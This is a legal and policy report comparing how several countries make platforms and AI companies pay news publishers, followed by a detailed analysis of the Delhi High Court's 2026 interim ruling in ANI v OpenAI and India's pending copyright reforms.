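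The Autorité de la concurrence punished Google for breaking promises it had made two years earlier, and India has no such promises to enforce. The regulator did not decide that AI companies must pay for training. *Google vs publishers*, a legal commentary from MediaLaws, stresses that the regulator left open whether Bard's use of articles infringed the press publishers' right.

Germany's experience is less encouraging for publishers. It created its first press publishers' right in 2013. When Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that wanted payment, Axel Springer lost so many visits that within weeks it let Google show its extracts for free. In 2019 the EU's top court ruled the law unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft. Germany adopted the EU version in 2021, and Corint Media, a collecting society for publishers, asked Google for €420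 million a year. In 2023 they agreed on an interim payment of €3.2 million a year while arbitrators considered the price. Germany and France have the same legal right, so the difference is due in large part to the French regulator.

Publishers can probably use Article 15 against an AI summary that copies their sentences, but it is less clear whether they can use it against one that restates the facts in new words. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's top court how Article 15 applies to chatbot answers. Training mostly falls under the directive's text and data mining exception, which includes an opt-out. The DPIIT committee rejected that approach for India.

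The European Parliament wants to change this. On 10 March 2026 it voted for what Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) called a permanent fix. The vote was 460 to 71, according to TONO's *Input to the bill on amendments to the Intellectual Property Act* (2026), a submission by Norway's music collecting society. The resolution asks the European Commission to look into better ways for copyright owners to refuse the use of their work in AI training, but it does not bind the Commission or change the law.

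### The AI Act is not a payment law

NDTV's account of the session put the AI Act's labelling duty next to the French and German payment rules, but the Act doesn't require any payment for news. Article 50 requires AI developers to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

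The labelling duty therefore falls partly on newsrooms. Readers would learn from a label that software wrote a summary, but not whose reporting the software used.

Another part of the Act, more useful to publishers, requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary may help a publisher find out whether a company used its site, which is close to one of Purie's demands, but the publisher would still need a contract or a lawsuit to get paid.

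### Norway pays for training, with public money

Norway is the only country on the list that had bought the right to train AI on its newspapers. On 19 December 2025, two months before the session, the National Library of Norway signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses text on behalf of Norwegian publishers and authors. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets the price at NOK 45 million (about $4.5 million) a year, adjusted for inflation. The library uses the text to train Norwegian and Sámi language models, which it shares royalty-free.

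The contract gives publishers several protections that the DPIIT committee's proposed licence would deny them. They can withdraw their titles from future training, and Kopinor can end the contract from 2028. The library may not train specialised models that can deliver news services, or pass its collection of articles to anyone else without the owners' agreement. But publishers cannot recall models that the library has already trained and shared.

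The Norwegian deal excludes the most commercially important uses. Greger (2026), in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, reported that publishers say the newest articles are worth most, and that for now the library can train only on articles published up to the end of 2024. The deal does not cover retrieval. It also does not make OpenAI or Google pay for anything, because the money comes from the Norwegian state budget.

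The money reached newspapers in November 2026. Publishers keep half and pass the other half to their journalists, but only to those who write, because the library trains only on text. Some of it goes to freelancers and the news agency NTB. Each newspaper's writers share their part equally. Journalists at Aftenposten, one of the country's largest newspapers, will typically receive NOK 2,000 to 4,000 each, while some at small local papers may get close to NOK 10,000. The journalists' union accepted equal shares because calculating individual ones would have cost millions of kroner in administration. Indian publishers would face the same choice between equal and individual shares on a far larger scale.

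Greger also quotes Pernille Børset, a lawyer for the Norwegian publishers' association, who said it had been hard to find the right price because nobody had done this before. The two sides plan to review the price. Payments from the state budget also depend on each new budget. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026) criticizes the 2027 budget for funding a second year of newspapers but not books, although Kopinor had already negotiated the book contract.

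Norway is also considering changes to its copyright law. *Endringer i åndsverkloven mv* (2026), a bill the Ministry of Culture and Equality presented in March, would introduce the EU's two-year press publishers' right and make collective licensing easier. The bill also contains the EU's text and data mining exception. Commercial developers could therefore train on open Norwegian news pages for free unless the publisher opted out, while the state paid for its own training. TONO, a music collecting society, objected that opt-outs do not work for such societies because they do not control the websites where their members' works appear. A parliamentary committee was still considering the bill in June.

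### South Africa's settlement with Google

South Africa used competition law. Its Competition Commission spent two years investigating how search, social media and AI companies affect the news media. In its provisional report of February 2025, it recommended that Google pay up to R500 million a year for up to five years, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Penalizes Google, Meta for Antitrust Moves* (2025).

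The Commission's reasoning is useful to Indian publishers because it estimated what Google and news sites each gained from the other. According to Press Council of South Africa's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025), the Commission estimated that Google gained R800 million from news in 2023 and sent news sites visits worth R200 million. It put the yearly imbalance in value at R300 million to R400 million, less than the R600 million difference between those two figures. Google's *A sustainable future for South African news requires innovation and collaboration* called the calculations inaccurate and said they would force one platform to subsidise certain publishers.

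On 13 November 2025 the Commission announced that Google and YouTube had agreed to a final support package of R688 million (about $40 million), according to Reuters' *What are the key remedies in South Africa's antitrust probe involving Google?* (2025). That is little more than a quarter of the R2.5 billion that Google might have paid over five years under the provisional report.

Markovitz (2025), who runs a media think tank at the University of Pretoria, called the outcome a "mostly pre-negotiated settlement" in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix*. Markovitz still defended it, because most of the remedies could start at once and a court fight would have left newsrooms without money for years. The settlement includes some controls on AI, but Google's money is general support for the media, not payment for AI training or summaries.

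### Canada's law and Meta's exit

The published accounts of the session do not mention Canada, although its law is one of the closest to Australia's code and shows the risk of such laws most clearly. The Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required search engines and social networks that carry news to bargain with Canadian publishers, with final-offer arbitration as the last step. A company could avoid this duty by removing news from its service.

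Meta avoided having to pay Canadian publishers by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, starting in August 2023. Researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university project, found that a year later the country's news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two networks. Local outlets suffered most because many had relied on Facebook to reach readers.

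Google also threatened to remove news, but negotiated a fixed payment of C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. In return, the government agreed to exempt Google from bargaining with each publisher. Officials had earlier estimated that their formula would cost Google about C$172 million. A non-profit created by publishers distributes the money, largely according to how many journalists each outlet employs.

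A fixed sum saves small publishers the cost of negotiating and limits what Google pays. It does not give AI companies permission to train on their articles. Several of Canada's largest news organisations sued OpenAI over training in November 2024, as the Google payments were starting.

### What India would need

India has more than 140,000 registered newspapers and magazines, although many no longer publish. If each publisher had to negotiate its own deal, the few large groups in the DNPA would have an advantage.

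| Model | What India would have to add | Likely result for small and regional outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining code (Australia, 2021) | Power to designate companies, a register of publishers, arbitrators, and permission to bargain jointly | Little, unless they bargain as a group |
| Charge with a fund (Australia, 2026) | A new tax and a public body to share out the money | Good, if the fund counts part-time local reporters |
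| Press publishers' right (EU) | A change to the Copyright Act, a collecting society and a regulator that acts quickly | Depends on the collecting society |
| Public licence (Norway) | Money from the state budget and a public model | Good, especially in languages with little digital text |
| Settlement (South Africa) | A competition case strong enough to make Google settle | Depends on what the regulator asks for |
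| Fixed payment (Canada) | A bargaining law and a company that prefers a known bill | Good, if staff numbers decide the shares |

Australia's charge looks best for small outlets in theory, but it may be the hardest to introduce. In April 2025, during trade tensions with the United States, India abolished a 6% tax on payments to foreign companies for online advertising. A similar charge for news would reverse that decision. Sharing the money by headcount would also be difficult in India, where many papers depend on stringers, local reporters paid by the story. Leaving stringers out of the count would give too much to newspapers with large city offices, but including them would encourage publishers to invent names.

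The European and South African models would require fewer new rules and institutions, because India's competition regulator is already investigating Google and can now accept settlements. But the investigation has been slow. Within nine months of France's new law, the French regulator had ordered Google to negotiate, whereas the Indian case has run for almost five years without a reported decision. Any settlement would bind only Google, not OpenAI or other chatbot companies.

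Norway's contract seems the easiest to copy. India wants models that work well in its own languages, and regional newspapers have text in those languages. If the government paid for that text, Indian developers could use a model trained on it without each having to buy news, which would ease the conflict between Purie's demand for payment and her wish for an Indian AI system. But newspapers in India already depend on government advertising, and another payment from the state could make them more cautious in criticising it. A collecting society controlled by publishers, as in Norway, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

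### Could AI companies do without Indian news?

An AI company could leave Indian articles out of future training without losing much, except perhaps in languages with little other text. Doing without them for retrieval is harder. A chatbot cut off from Indian news sites could still answer questions about India by restating facts from foreign news agencies, government websites and social media. Those sources would be enough for a budget speech or a cricket score. But the local paper may be the only source on a court case in Nagpur or a water shortage in one district of Kerala, and without it the chatbot would give an unreliable answer or none.

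Meta could drop news in Canada because people mostly use Facebook for other things. Google's threats in Australia and Canada were less convincing, since people expect a search engine to find news, and it ended up paying in both countries. AI companies are probably somewhere between Meta and Google. Most questions to a chatbot are not about news, but an assistant that knows nothing about current events in India would lose users to rivals. But one large Indian publisher willing to sell would weaken other publishers' bargaining position, because its reports would give AI companies most of the national facts.

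An Indian law that charges only companies that use news would protect small publishers least, because a company could pay a few national groups and block news from everyone else. Australia's charge avoids this problem because it is based on revenue earned in Australia. An AI company could escape a similar Indian charge only by giving up its Indian revenue, which is still small for many AI companies but likely to grow.

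## The Delhi High Court's July 2026 ruling in ANI v OpenAI, and the appeals

On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to make OpenAI stop using articles by the news agency ANI. He found that OpenAI copies articles when it stores them for training, but that this copying is fair dealing, which needs no permission. His findings are prima facie, so they do not bind the court at the final trial. ANI and OpenAI have each challenged part of the findings before two judges of the same court.

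### The suit

ANI sells news to other media organisations, which may publish it but not resell it. It also earns money from advertising on its own website and social media channels. On 3 October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI a licence to all its digital content for $7.5 million. No deal followed, and ANI's lawsuit came before the court on 19 November.

The Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) divides the lawsuit into a training claim and an output claim. ANI says OpenAI copied and stored its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduces ANI's work in its answers. ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing or otherwise using ANI's work, and to make it delete what it held.

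At the first hearing the judge set out four questions, which he answered provisionally in July 2026.

| Question | Provisional answer |
|---|---|
| Can an Indian court hear the case, although OpenAI's servers are in the United States? | Yes |
| Does storing ANI's articles for training infringe its copyright? | No. Storage is copying, but fair dealing covers it |
| Do ChatGPT's answers infringe ANI's copyright? | No, judging by ANI's examples |
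| Is OpenAI's use fair dealing under section 52 of the Copyright Act? | Yes, for training |

The judge also appointed two independent advisers, the lawyer Adarsh Ramanujan and the law professor Arul George Scaria. They disagreed on most of the main questions, and the best objections to the ruling often come from one of them.

Six organisations joined the case to argue points of law. The DNPA, the Indian Music Industry and the Federation of Indian Publishers, which represents book publishers, supported ANI. The start-up Flux Labs AI and two policy groups, the Broadband India Forum and the Indian Governance and Policy Project (IGAP), supported OpenAI.

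The DNPA was therefore already arguing in court that training without permission is illegal when it hosted the New Delhi session. The judge heard arguments on 21 days, including 20 February 2026, four days after the session. The hearings began in February 2025 and ended on 27 March 2026, when he reserved judgment. He did not restrain OpenAI in the meantime. *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, a case summary by the law firm CMS, explains that he saw no immediate harm because OpenAI had already excluded ANI's site from its crawlers.

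### Indian law and American servers

OpenAI stores its training data and trains its models in the United States. It argued that an Indian court could not judge what it did there.

The judge readily found that the court had the power to hear the case. Section 62 of the Copyright Act lets an owner sue where it does business, and ANI's registered office is in Delhi. OpenAI also has paying customers in the city, and ANI obtained its sample answers from ChatGPT there.

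It is harder to say whether the Act applies to training in America. The judge accepted that the Act has no force outside India. But he described storage on an American server as the last step in a chain that begins when OpenAI fetches an article from India and sends it abroad. He reasoned that if he looked only at that step, companies could escape Indian copyright law by moving their servers. He also declined to separate training from ChatGPT's answers, which users receive in India.

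Scaria sided with OpenAI on this point. In his view, fetching data from India does not bring training under Indian law if all the training happens elsewhere. He noted that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim against the image-generation company Stability AI in a British court, because the training took place outside Britain.

The judge relied on a 2022 Delhi ruling against the messaging service Telegram, whose servers were in Singapore. OpenAI replied that the infringement in that case happened in Delhi, because people there were receiving pirated course material through Telegram, whereas nobody in India receives OpenAI's training data.

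The judge's worry about evasion is reasonable, but OpenAI's objection is serious. Copyright gives ANI control over copying, and the relevant copy is arguably made where the crawler saves it. The link to ChatGPT's answers does little to meet this objection, because the judge also found that ANI's sample answers had not come from training.

If this part of the ruling is upheld on appeal, it will weaken one of the main objections to DPIIT's proposed licence. The Cyril Shroff Centre had warned that developers training abroad might owe nothing, while Indian start-ups would have to pay. Under the judge's reasoning, Indian copyright law would cover both.

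### Storage counts as copying

OpenAI admitted that it stores articles at least temporarily, but argued that this was only an intermediate step and that no human reads the stored text. It also said its models learn grammar, syntax and patterns of language from an article, not the author's particular expression. Scaria largely agreed. He argued that the Act treats storage as part of reproducing a work and does not give owners a separate right to control storage.

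The DNPA answered that the Act does not distinguish between expressive and non-expressive uses. The judge agreed with the publishers and found that even temporary electronic storage is reproduction, whatever its purpose.

An AI company that stores Indian articles now needs a copyright exception to cover every one of them, which is the publishers' clearest gain from the ruling. The court rejected OpenAI's argument, and Nasscom and the CCIA had made much the same one when they opposed DPIIT's plan. But the judge did not decide whether turning the text into numbers for training creates further copies, which Ramanujan considered a technical question for the trial.

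### Private use and research

OpenAI relied on the part of section 52(1)(a) that covers private or personal use, including research. ANI wanted the judge to read this part narrowly, as an exception to the owner's rights. He instead treated section 52 as a set of rights for users, which courts should read generously. Earlier Delhi decisions and a 2004 ruling by Canada's Supreme Court supported this reading.

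ANI's simplest objection was that OpenAI copies for profit. The judge replied that Parliament had expressly limited several other clauses of section 52 to non-commercial uses, but not this one. Critics and reporters can rely on other parts of the same clause even though they are paid. The Canadian court had also accepted that lawyers do research when they work for paying clients.

The judge distinguished two Indian precedents that seemed to help ANI. In 1996 the Delhi High Court refused this defence to companies that published old exam papers, and in 2019 the Bombay High Court refused it to the music streaming service Wynk. The judge reasoned that those companies supplied the works themselves to customers, whereas OpenAI keeps the articles in closed storage and gives the public only a model trained on them.

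He also considered that use "purely private". Dictionary definitions of "private" cover companies and closed groups as well as individuals, and the Supreme Court had once applied the clause to an educational institution that staged a ballet. Ramanujan said the Supreme Court had not really considered the point. He accepted that the training process is private but argued that the use is not, because training produces answers for the public.

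Ramanujan also argued that "private" and "personal" overlap and together limit the clause to individuals. The judge objected that this would make the word "private" redundant. But under his own reading, private use already covers individuals and companies, so the word "personal", which Parliament added in 2012, changes very little.

The clause's history supports him less than he suggested. Parliament has widened it twice, but when it replaced "private study" with "private use" in 1994, the stated reason was that a narrow reading could lead to "harassment to public". That sounds more like concern for ordinary people than for companies.

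The judge then had to decide whether training is research. He noted that research usually comes before a finished product and stays out of public view, as when a chemist develops a drug. Training analyses stored text to improve a model's predictions, and he considered this a form of research. Parliament could not have foreseen this in 2012, but Indian courts may apply the wording of old laws to new technology. In 1996, for example, the Supreme Court let an expert on typewriting give evidence under an 1872 law.

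The judge's reasoning on private research is probably the weakest part of the ruling, because he did not say where research ends and ordinary product development begins. A company might copy thousands of textbooks and study them out of public view to build a new, paid exam-preparation app. Under the judge's reasoning, that would seem to be private research too, and the company could lose only if the court found the copying unfair.

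ANI makes this objection in its appeal. Srivastava, in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, reports that ANI argues section 52 is a closed list of purposes, unlike American fair use. ANI says the judge widened the list beyond what Parliament wrote by treating large-scale commercial copying as private use. If nearly all internal analysis counts as research, an Indian judge would go almost directly to whether the copying was fair, as an American judge can.

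In the ruling's defence, the judge did require a listed purpose, and the Canadian court had also read "research" broadly in a law with a closed list. The objection is strongest against the broad readings of "research" and "private" together, because a broad meaning of "research" would open the list less if "private" still meant individuals.

### Where the copy came from

ANI and its supporters also argued that an unlicensed copy is an infringing copy, and that the clause does not protect the storage of infringing copies. This argument depended on the commas in the 2012 Explanation on electronic storage, which affect what must not itself be an infringing copy. The Explanation mentions "the incidental storage of any computer programme" just before that condition.

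The judge applied the condition only to computer programs. Otherwise, he said, a researcher could photocopy a page in a library but could not scan it. ANI's reading would also largely cancel the protection, because people usually rely on fair dealing when they have no licence.

The judge noted that OpenAI had used articles freely available on ANI's website, and ANI did not claim that OpenAI had bypassed a paywall or taken its work from a pirate site. A newspaper whose paywalled articles were used in training could therefore argue that its case is different. The judge's reading of the commas would count against that argument, but he also cited an American ruling that treated lawfully bought books differently from pirated ones.

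### Whether the copying was fair

The judge found that Indian courts had used several different tests of fairness. He chose three questions for this case and answered all of them in OpenAI's favour:

- whether OpenAI used ANI's work only for training
- whether the use would compete with ANI or damage its legitimate interests
- whether ChatGPT serves the public interest

None of these concerns how much of a work OpenAI took. The Madras High Court considered the quantity and quality of the copying in a 1958 case, and the Delhi High Court had cited an English test that includes the amount taken. The Indian Music Industry argued that copying entire works cannot be fair. OpenAI's supporters replied that what matters is how much reaches the public. That may be a good answer, but the judge would have had to weigh it if he had considered the amount taken.

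The judge's finding that OpenAI used the articles only for training is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the ruling. He said nobody had shown him any other use, but he had earlier found that ChatGPT probably retrieved ANI's articles from the web to write the sample answers, which is a separate use from training.

On competition, the judge compared ANI, which reports and sells news, with ChatGPT, which also writes code, translates and drafts text. When ChatGPT answers a question about news, it gives a short summary and refers to the source. ANI had presented no evidence of lost subscribers, income or market share.

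The missing evidence weakened ANI's case. But ChatGPT could still harm ANI's news business, however many people use it for other things. Someone who asks it for the latest news from ANI may have no reason to visit ANI's site.

A DNPA member that depends on advertising might do better than ANI, which also earns money by selling news to other organisations. The newspaper could offer its own traffic data and the American experiment on AI Overviews as evidence. But that experiment studied Google's retrieval-based summaries, and the newspaper would still have to show that OpenAI's training caused its loss.

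The judge accepted that the American four-factor test does not apply in India. He then relied on three American fair use rulings to conclude that AI training serves a different purpose from journalism. Delhi judges had borrowed the American idea of "transformative" use before, in cases about study guides. Ramanujan pointed out that those cases did not concern private use or research.

The judge also used only part of one of those rulings, *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books. He relied on its finding that training is highly transformative but did not discuss its comments on how AI training could affect the market for news, which the DNPA had cited.

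In its appeal, ANI says the judge should have considered the market for licences. OpenAI pays the Financial Times and other publishers for their content, and ANI argues that it is hard to see what purpose those licences serve if training is free.

This argument has some force but is not conclusive. Many of the contracts also cover current articles and summaries, and a licence with an American newspaper can prevent a very expensive lawsuit. ANI's argument is also partly circular, because a publisher loses a licence fee only if the law or something else would have made OpenAI pay one.

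Finally, the judge listed ChatGPT's benefits for education, research, translation and people with disabilities. Few people would dispute these benefits, but he needed to compare ChatGPT with and without payment to publishers, and the benefits may be much the same either way.

### Why ANI's sample answers failed

ANI gave nine examples of ChatGPT answers that drew on articles published between 9 August and 30 September 2024. Training had ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and in April 2024 for GPT-4o, so the models could not have memorised these articles and ChatGPT must have found them online.

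This made the examples useless as evidence of memorisation. In November 2025, a court in Munich had found OpenAI liable because ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in reply to simple requests. The claimant had excluded online search, so the words had to come from the model. ANI had no comparable test. Another publisher could run one by turning search off and asking about articles older than the training cut-off.

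The examples could still have shown that ChatGPT copies what it retrieves. At the hearings, ANI focused on one, an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, the Indian javelin thrower who had just won Olympic silver behind a Pakistani rival. She spoke Hindi, and ANI translated her words into English.

ANI first asked ChatGPT what she had said about the Pakistani champion, and got a summary in different words. It then asked, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said". ChatGPT gave part of her quotation in words close to ANI's and added its own explanation. The judge called the second request adversarial, meaning ANI had designed it to make the system misbehave.

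He gave several reasons why the answer did not infringe ANI's copyright. The quotation was only a small part of a much longer article, and Indian courts compare works as a whole. He also applied the principle that a person who gives a public speech owns the copyright in it. On that view, Chopra's mother owned the rights to her words and to their translation, and ANI had not shown that she had transferred either right.

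Parts of this reasoning are open to doubt. Asking for someone's exact words is an ordinary request for a reader to make, and hardly a trick. The judge also did not separately consider whether the English wording chosen by ANI's translator has its own protection. This could matter to many Indian newsrooms, which often interview people in one language and publish in another.

His other detailed example supports him better. ANI had asked ChatGPT for the latest news from ANI's website. One ANI headline was "Indian indices opened in green after ease in US inflation". ChatGPT wrote that Indian stock markets "saw a positive opening" after data showed that American inflation was easing. The two sentences share facts, which copyright does not protect, but very little wording.

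The judge did not examine the remaining examples in detail, because ANI had not argued them at the hearings. He noted that ANI had not responded to a document in which OpenAI compared each answer with the original article. He also said that a news publisher must show closer similarity than a songwriter, because a news report exists to convey facts. If other courts follow him, publishers will find it difficult to win cases over AI summaries that rephrase their reports.

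### Retrieval

The ruling is least clear about retrieval, which probably matters most to publishers that depend on readers' visits. In the article *ANI v OpenAI*, published before the ruling, Sudheendra (2026) named ChatGPT's web search as one of the most contested issues at the final hearings. But ANI had not raised retrieval in its written claim, so Ramanujan thought the issue should wait for the trial.

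In his conclusion, the judge provisionally found that ChatGPT's retrieval-based answers do not infringe, because they are not substantially similar to ANI's articles. He made this finding even though, as he noted, ANI had not pleaded the point.

That covers what the user sees, but not the temporary copy of ANI's article that the system makes to write its answer. By the judge's reasoning, even temporary storage is copying. He found that fair dealing covers storage for training, but he did not do the same analysis for retrieval.

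OpenAI might find it harder to defend this copy, because looking up one article to answer one customer's question is less like research on language and more like the services in the exam-paper and streaming cases. But the customer receives only a summary, usually with a link, and the copy may last only a few seconds. A newspaper that wants to test this would have to make retrieval a separate part of its claim, which ANI did not do.

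### Why the judge refused an injunction

A claimant seeking an interim injunction in India must normally show a prima facie case, greater inconvenience to itself than to the other side, and harm that money cannot repair. In intellectual property disputes, judges also consider the public interest. ANI had failed the first requirement, but the judge still considered the others.

The judge reasoned that because ANI had offered to license its content for $7.5 million, money could compensate it after a trial, whereas an injunction could disrupt OpenAI's business in ways that would be hard to value. He did not treat the offer as proof that ANI had suffered no harm. Ramanujan, who supported ANI's side on fair dealing, also thought that damages could compensate it and that a blanket injunction would hurt millions of users.

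ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not, and the judge also counted this against it. By then, OpenAI had itself blocked ANI's site for both training and search. ANI answered that its subscribers publish the same articles on their own websites, where OpenAI can still find them. The judge said those subscribers could block OpenAI too.

This would be hard for ANI to arrange, because it depends on selling its reports to many outlets and does not control their websites. DPIIT's committee had cited the same problem when it rejected opt-outs. ANI could write future contracts that require subscribers to block AI crawlers, but some subscribers might then pay less or buy from another agency, and the new terms would not affect copies that OpenAI has already collected.

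In considering the public interest, the judge said that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources, and that an injunction would hurt models being developed in India. He opened his judgment by mentioning one of these models, which the Indian company Sarvam AI launched on 18 February 2026, two days after the publishers' session.

He gave no figures for the cost of licences. OpenAI has stayed in business after signing contracts with several publishers, but that is little evidence of what a small Indian developer could afford. DPIIT's committee had the same concern and addressed it by proposing a single payment for all works instead of free use.

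ANI's appeal disputes the finding of harm on another ground. It argues that losing ANI's articles could hardly damage the development of AI, because OpenAI had said they were a tiny part of its training data. This seems right for an order covering ANI alone, especially as OpenAI had already stopped visiting its site. But ANI also wanted OpenAI to delete stored articles, which OpenAI said would conflict with its duty under American law to preserve training data. And if ANI had won, other publishers would probably have asked for similar orders.

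### What the trial still has to decide

The judge wrote that his observations would have no bearing on the final outcome. At trial, ANI can bring technical experts and demand documents. It still has to show which of its articles OpenAI used, because the judge found that its written claim gave no factual basis for a finding on training. He examined the legal question anyway, since OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's work. Publishers cannot easily find out what OpenAI's training data contain, which is one reason Kalli Purie's demand for disclosure matters in court as well as in negotiations.

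At trial, the court could also revisit memorisation, which the judge called a disputed question of fact at best. Different evidence might change his view of competition too.

The judge made no finding on false stories attributed to ANI. ANI's lawyer had cited an American case in which publishers accused the AI company Cohere of inventing articles and attributing them to the publishers, and the New York court let that claim continue. None of the four questions before the Delhi court covers this problem. It is closer to trademark law or passing off, the legal claim against someone who presents goods as another person's, than to copyright, because an invented article copies nothing.

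The ruling also does not prevent a compulsory licence, because the judge interpreted the Copyright Act as it stands and Parliament can change it. Thyagarajan points out in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the ruling does not establish that AI companies can never need a licence for training. However, the judge's view of fair dealing strengthens the Cyril Shroff Centre's objection that DPIIT's committee had not shown training to be illegal.

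In the meantime, the ruling weakens publishers' bargaining position. The practising lawyers Bhalla and Singhal conclude in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms* that it reduces the pressure on AI companies to sign licences with Indian publishers. This is probably true of licences for training, but less so of licences for access to live news.

### The appeals

ANI appealed in early September. On 15 September, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora told OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). They did not restrain OpenAI in the meantime.

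Under *Wander v. Antox*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision, appeal judges normally leave an interim order alone unless the first judge acted arbitrarily or ignored settled law, even if they would have decided differently. ANI's best arguments are therefore about the meaning of the Act, including whether "private use" can cover a company that copies on this scale. It is less likely to overturn the judge's view of the sample answers.

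OpenAI won in July but still objects to one of the findings. In a filing dated 21 November, it asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, as Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reported. Such a ruling would be safer for OpenAI than a finding of fair dealing, which depends on the facts and could change at trial or in another publisher's case. It would protect the company against most Indian claims about training. The court was due to take up the dispute on 5 December 2026.

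Two questions in the appeals matter most to other publishers. The table shows what each combination of answers would mean for AI training if later courts followed them and Parliament did not change the law.

| | Training is fair dealing | Training is not fair dealing |
|---|---|---|
| **Indian law covers training abroad** | No developer needs a licence | Indian and foreign developers both need licences |
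| **Indian law does not cover training abroad** | No developer needs a licence | Only developers that train in India need licences |

The bottom-right outcome would be the worst for start-ups that train models in India. Publishers would gain little from it, because the companies with the most money would owe them nothing.

The appeal judges may not answer either question. They could uphold the refusal of an injunction because money can compensate ANI later, and leave the meaning of fair dealing to the trial. Even if ANI won completely on appeal, it would get an injunction but no money. OpenAI says it no longer collects articles from ANI's own website, so the injunction would mainly affect articles OpenAI has already stored and copies on subscribers' sites. It would be more useful to ANI as a threat in licence negotiations.

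## The government's response from February to December 2026

In February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, said publishers should get a fair share of the revenue their journalism produces. By early December the government had not required any AI company to pay them. DPIIT's second working paper on AI and copyright, promised for about February, had not been published by October. MeitY had also postponed a paper on regulating AI, but nothing Vaishnaw said when he announced the paper suggested it would cover payment for news.

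### What Vaishnaw said at the summit

On 17 February, the day after the publishers' session, a reporter asked Vaishnaw about payment for news. He replied that "there has to be a fair distribution of the revenue" from conventional media's work, BestMediaInfo (2026) reported. Vaishnaw is also minister for information and broadcasting, so he oversees policy on the media and AI, but not copyright.

Vaishnaw mentions neither training nor AI summaries in his quoted remarks. The Logical Indian's *IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Advocates Fair Compensation For News Creators* (2026) reported that he wanted payment for both, which would go further than DPIIT's proposed licence. Exchange4media's *Ashwini Vaishnaw highlights revenue fairness for news creators* (2026) reported that he was speaking about digital and "Big Tech" platforms that use traditional media's content. That use could include ordinary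 search results and social media posts.

Vaishnaw also said the government was talking to digital platforms, and that they were interested in a way to pay news creators fairly. The reports do not name the platforms or give any terms. Such interest would commit a company to little. Google was already paying the Times of India in a pilot, and a company can willingly pay publishers it chooses and still oppose a law requiring it to pay them all.

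The Logical Indian reported that Vaishnaw called copyright complex because developers train many AI systems on material in the public domain. Lawyers use "public domain" for works that copyright no longer protects, but many people use it for anything openly available online, including recent news articles. Vaishnaw probably meant it in the broader sense, since he added that complexity was no excuse for ignoring creators' rights.

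He proposed no law, royalty rate or deadline for paying publishers. He was more definite about deepfakes, saying that India needed "much stronger regulation" and that the government had begun discussing it with the industry.

The summit's final declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not mention copyright, news or payment for content. In it, 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed aims such as cheaper access to AI and more training for workers. The omission is weak evidence of India's intentions, because the declaration relies on voluntary measures and national law normally governs payment for news.

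### The missing second working paper

In December 2025 Himani Pande, who chaired DPIIT's committee, said a second working paper would follow in about two months. LexisNexis reported that the government would then probably ask Parliament to amend the Copyright Act. The compulsory licence for AI training therefore had to wait for the second paper, even though that paper covered a different subject.

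The second paper was to focus on whether copyright protects works made with AI and who counts as their author. Gupta (2025) reported in *Centre plans second paper on AI-generated content* that the committee would consider how far a person's instructions to an AI system amount to creative work. For example, if an NDTV editor had a chatbot write a report from council meeting notes and then corrected two sentences, the committee would have to consider whether NDTV owned copyright in the report or whether a rival could reprint it.

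Publishers that use AI in their newsrooms need an answer to this question, but an answer would not make AI companies pay them. The paper was also to cover liability for infringing output, which matters more to publishers whose readers now get the news from AI summaries.

Parliament could introduce a royalty for AI training without first deciding who owns a chatbot's output. But DPIIT chose to address both the royalty and authorship before proposing an amendment, so a delay on authorship also delays the royalty.

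The timetable was optimistic from the start. The committee had taken more than seven months to produce its first paper, and at that pace the second would have been ready around July. DPIIT then extended public comment on the first paper by 30 days, to 6 February, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). That left only a few days before the date promised for the second paper.

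The committee had still not prepared its second paper on 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Members recalled that the committee had promised the paper within two months of finishing the first. The newspaper's owner helped found the DNPA and has an interest in the outcome, but the claim that the paper did not yet exist is easy to check. DPIIT does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

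### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers have been more cautious in Parliament than Pande was in December. On 16 December 2025 junior commerce minister Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, Parliament's lower house, that the government was reviewing whether the Copyright Act could deal with generative AI. He was answering the opposition MP Shashi Tharoor, according to Thyagarajan's *Copyright Act being reviewed to address challenges posed by generative AI*.

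In another answer, given while the committee was studying comments on its first paper, the government said the committee would use those comments to decide whether India needed changes to the Act or new policy guidelines, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre studying AI's impact on copyright, organic farming support expanded in AP*. The choice matters to publishers because guidelines could encourage AI companies to sign contracts, but only a change in the law could take away publishers' right to refuse and give them a royalty in return.

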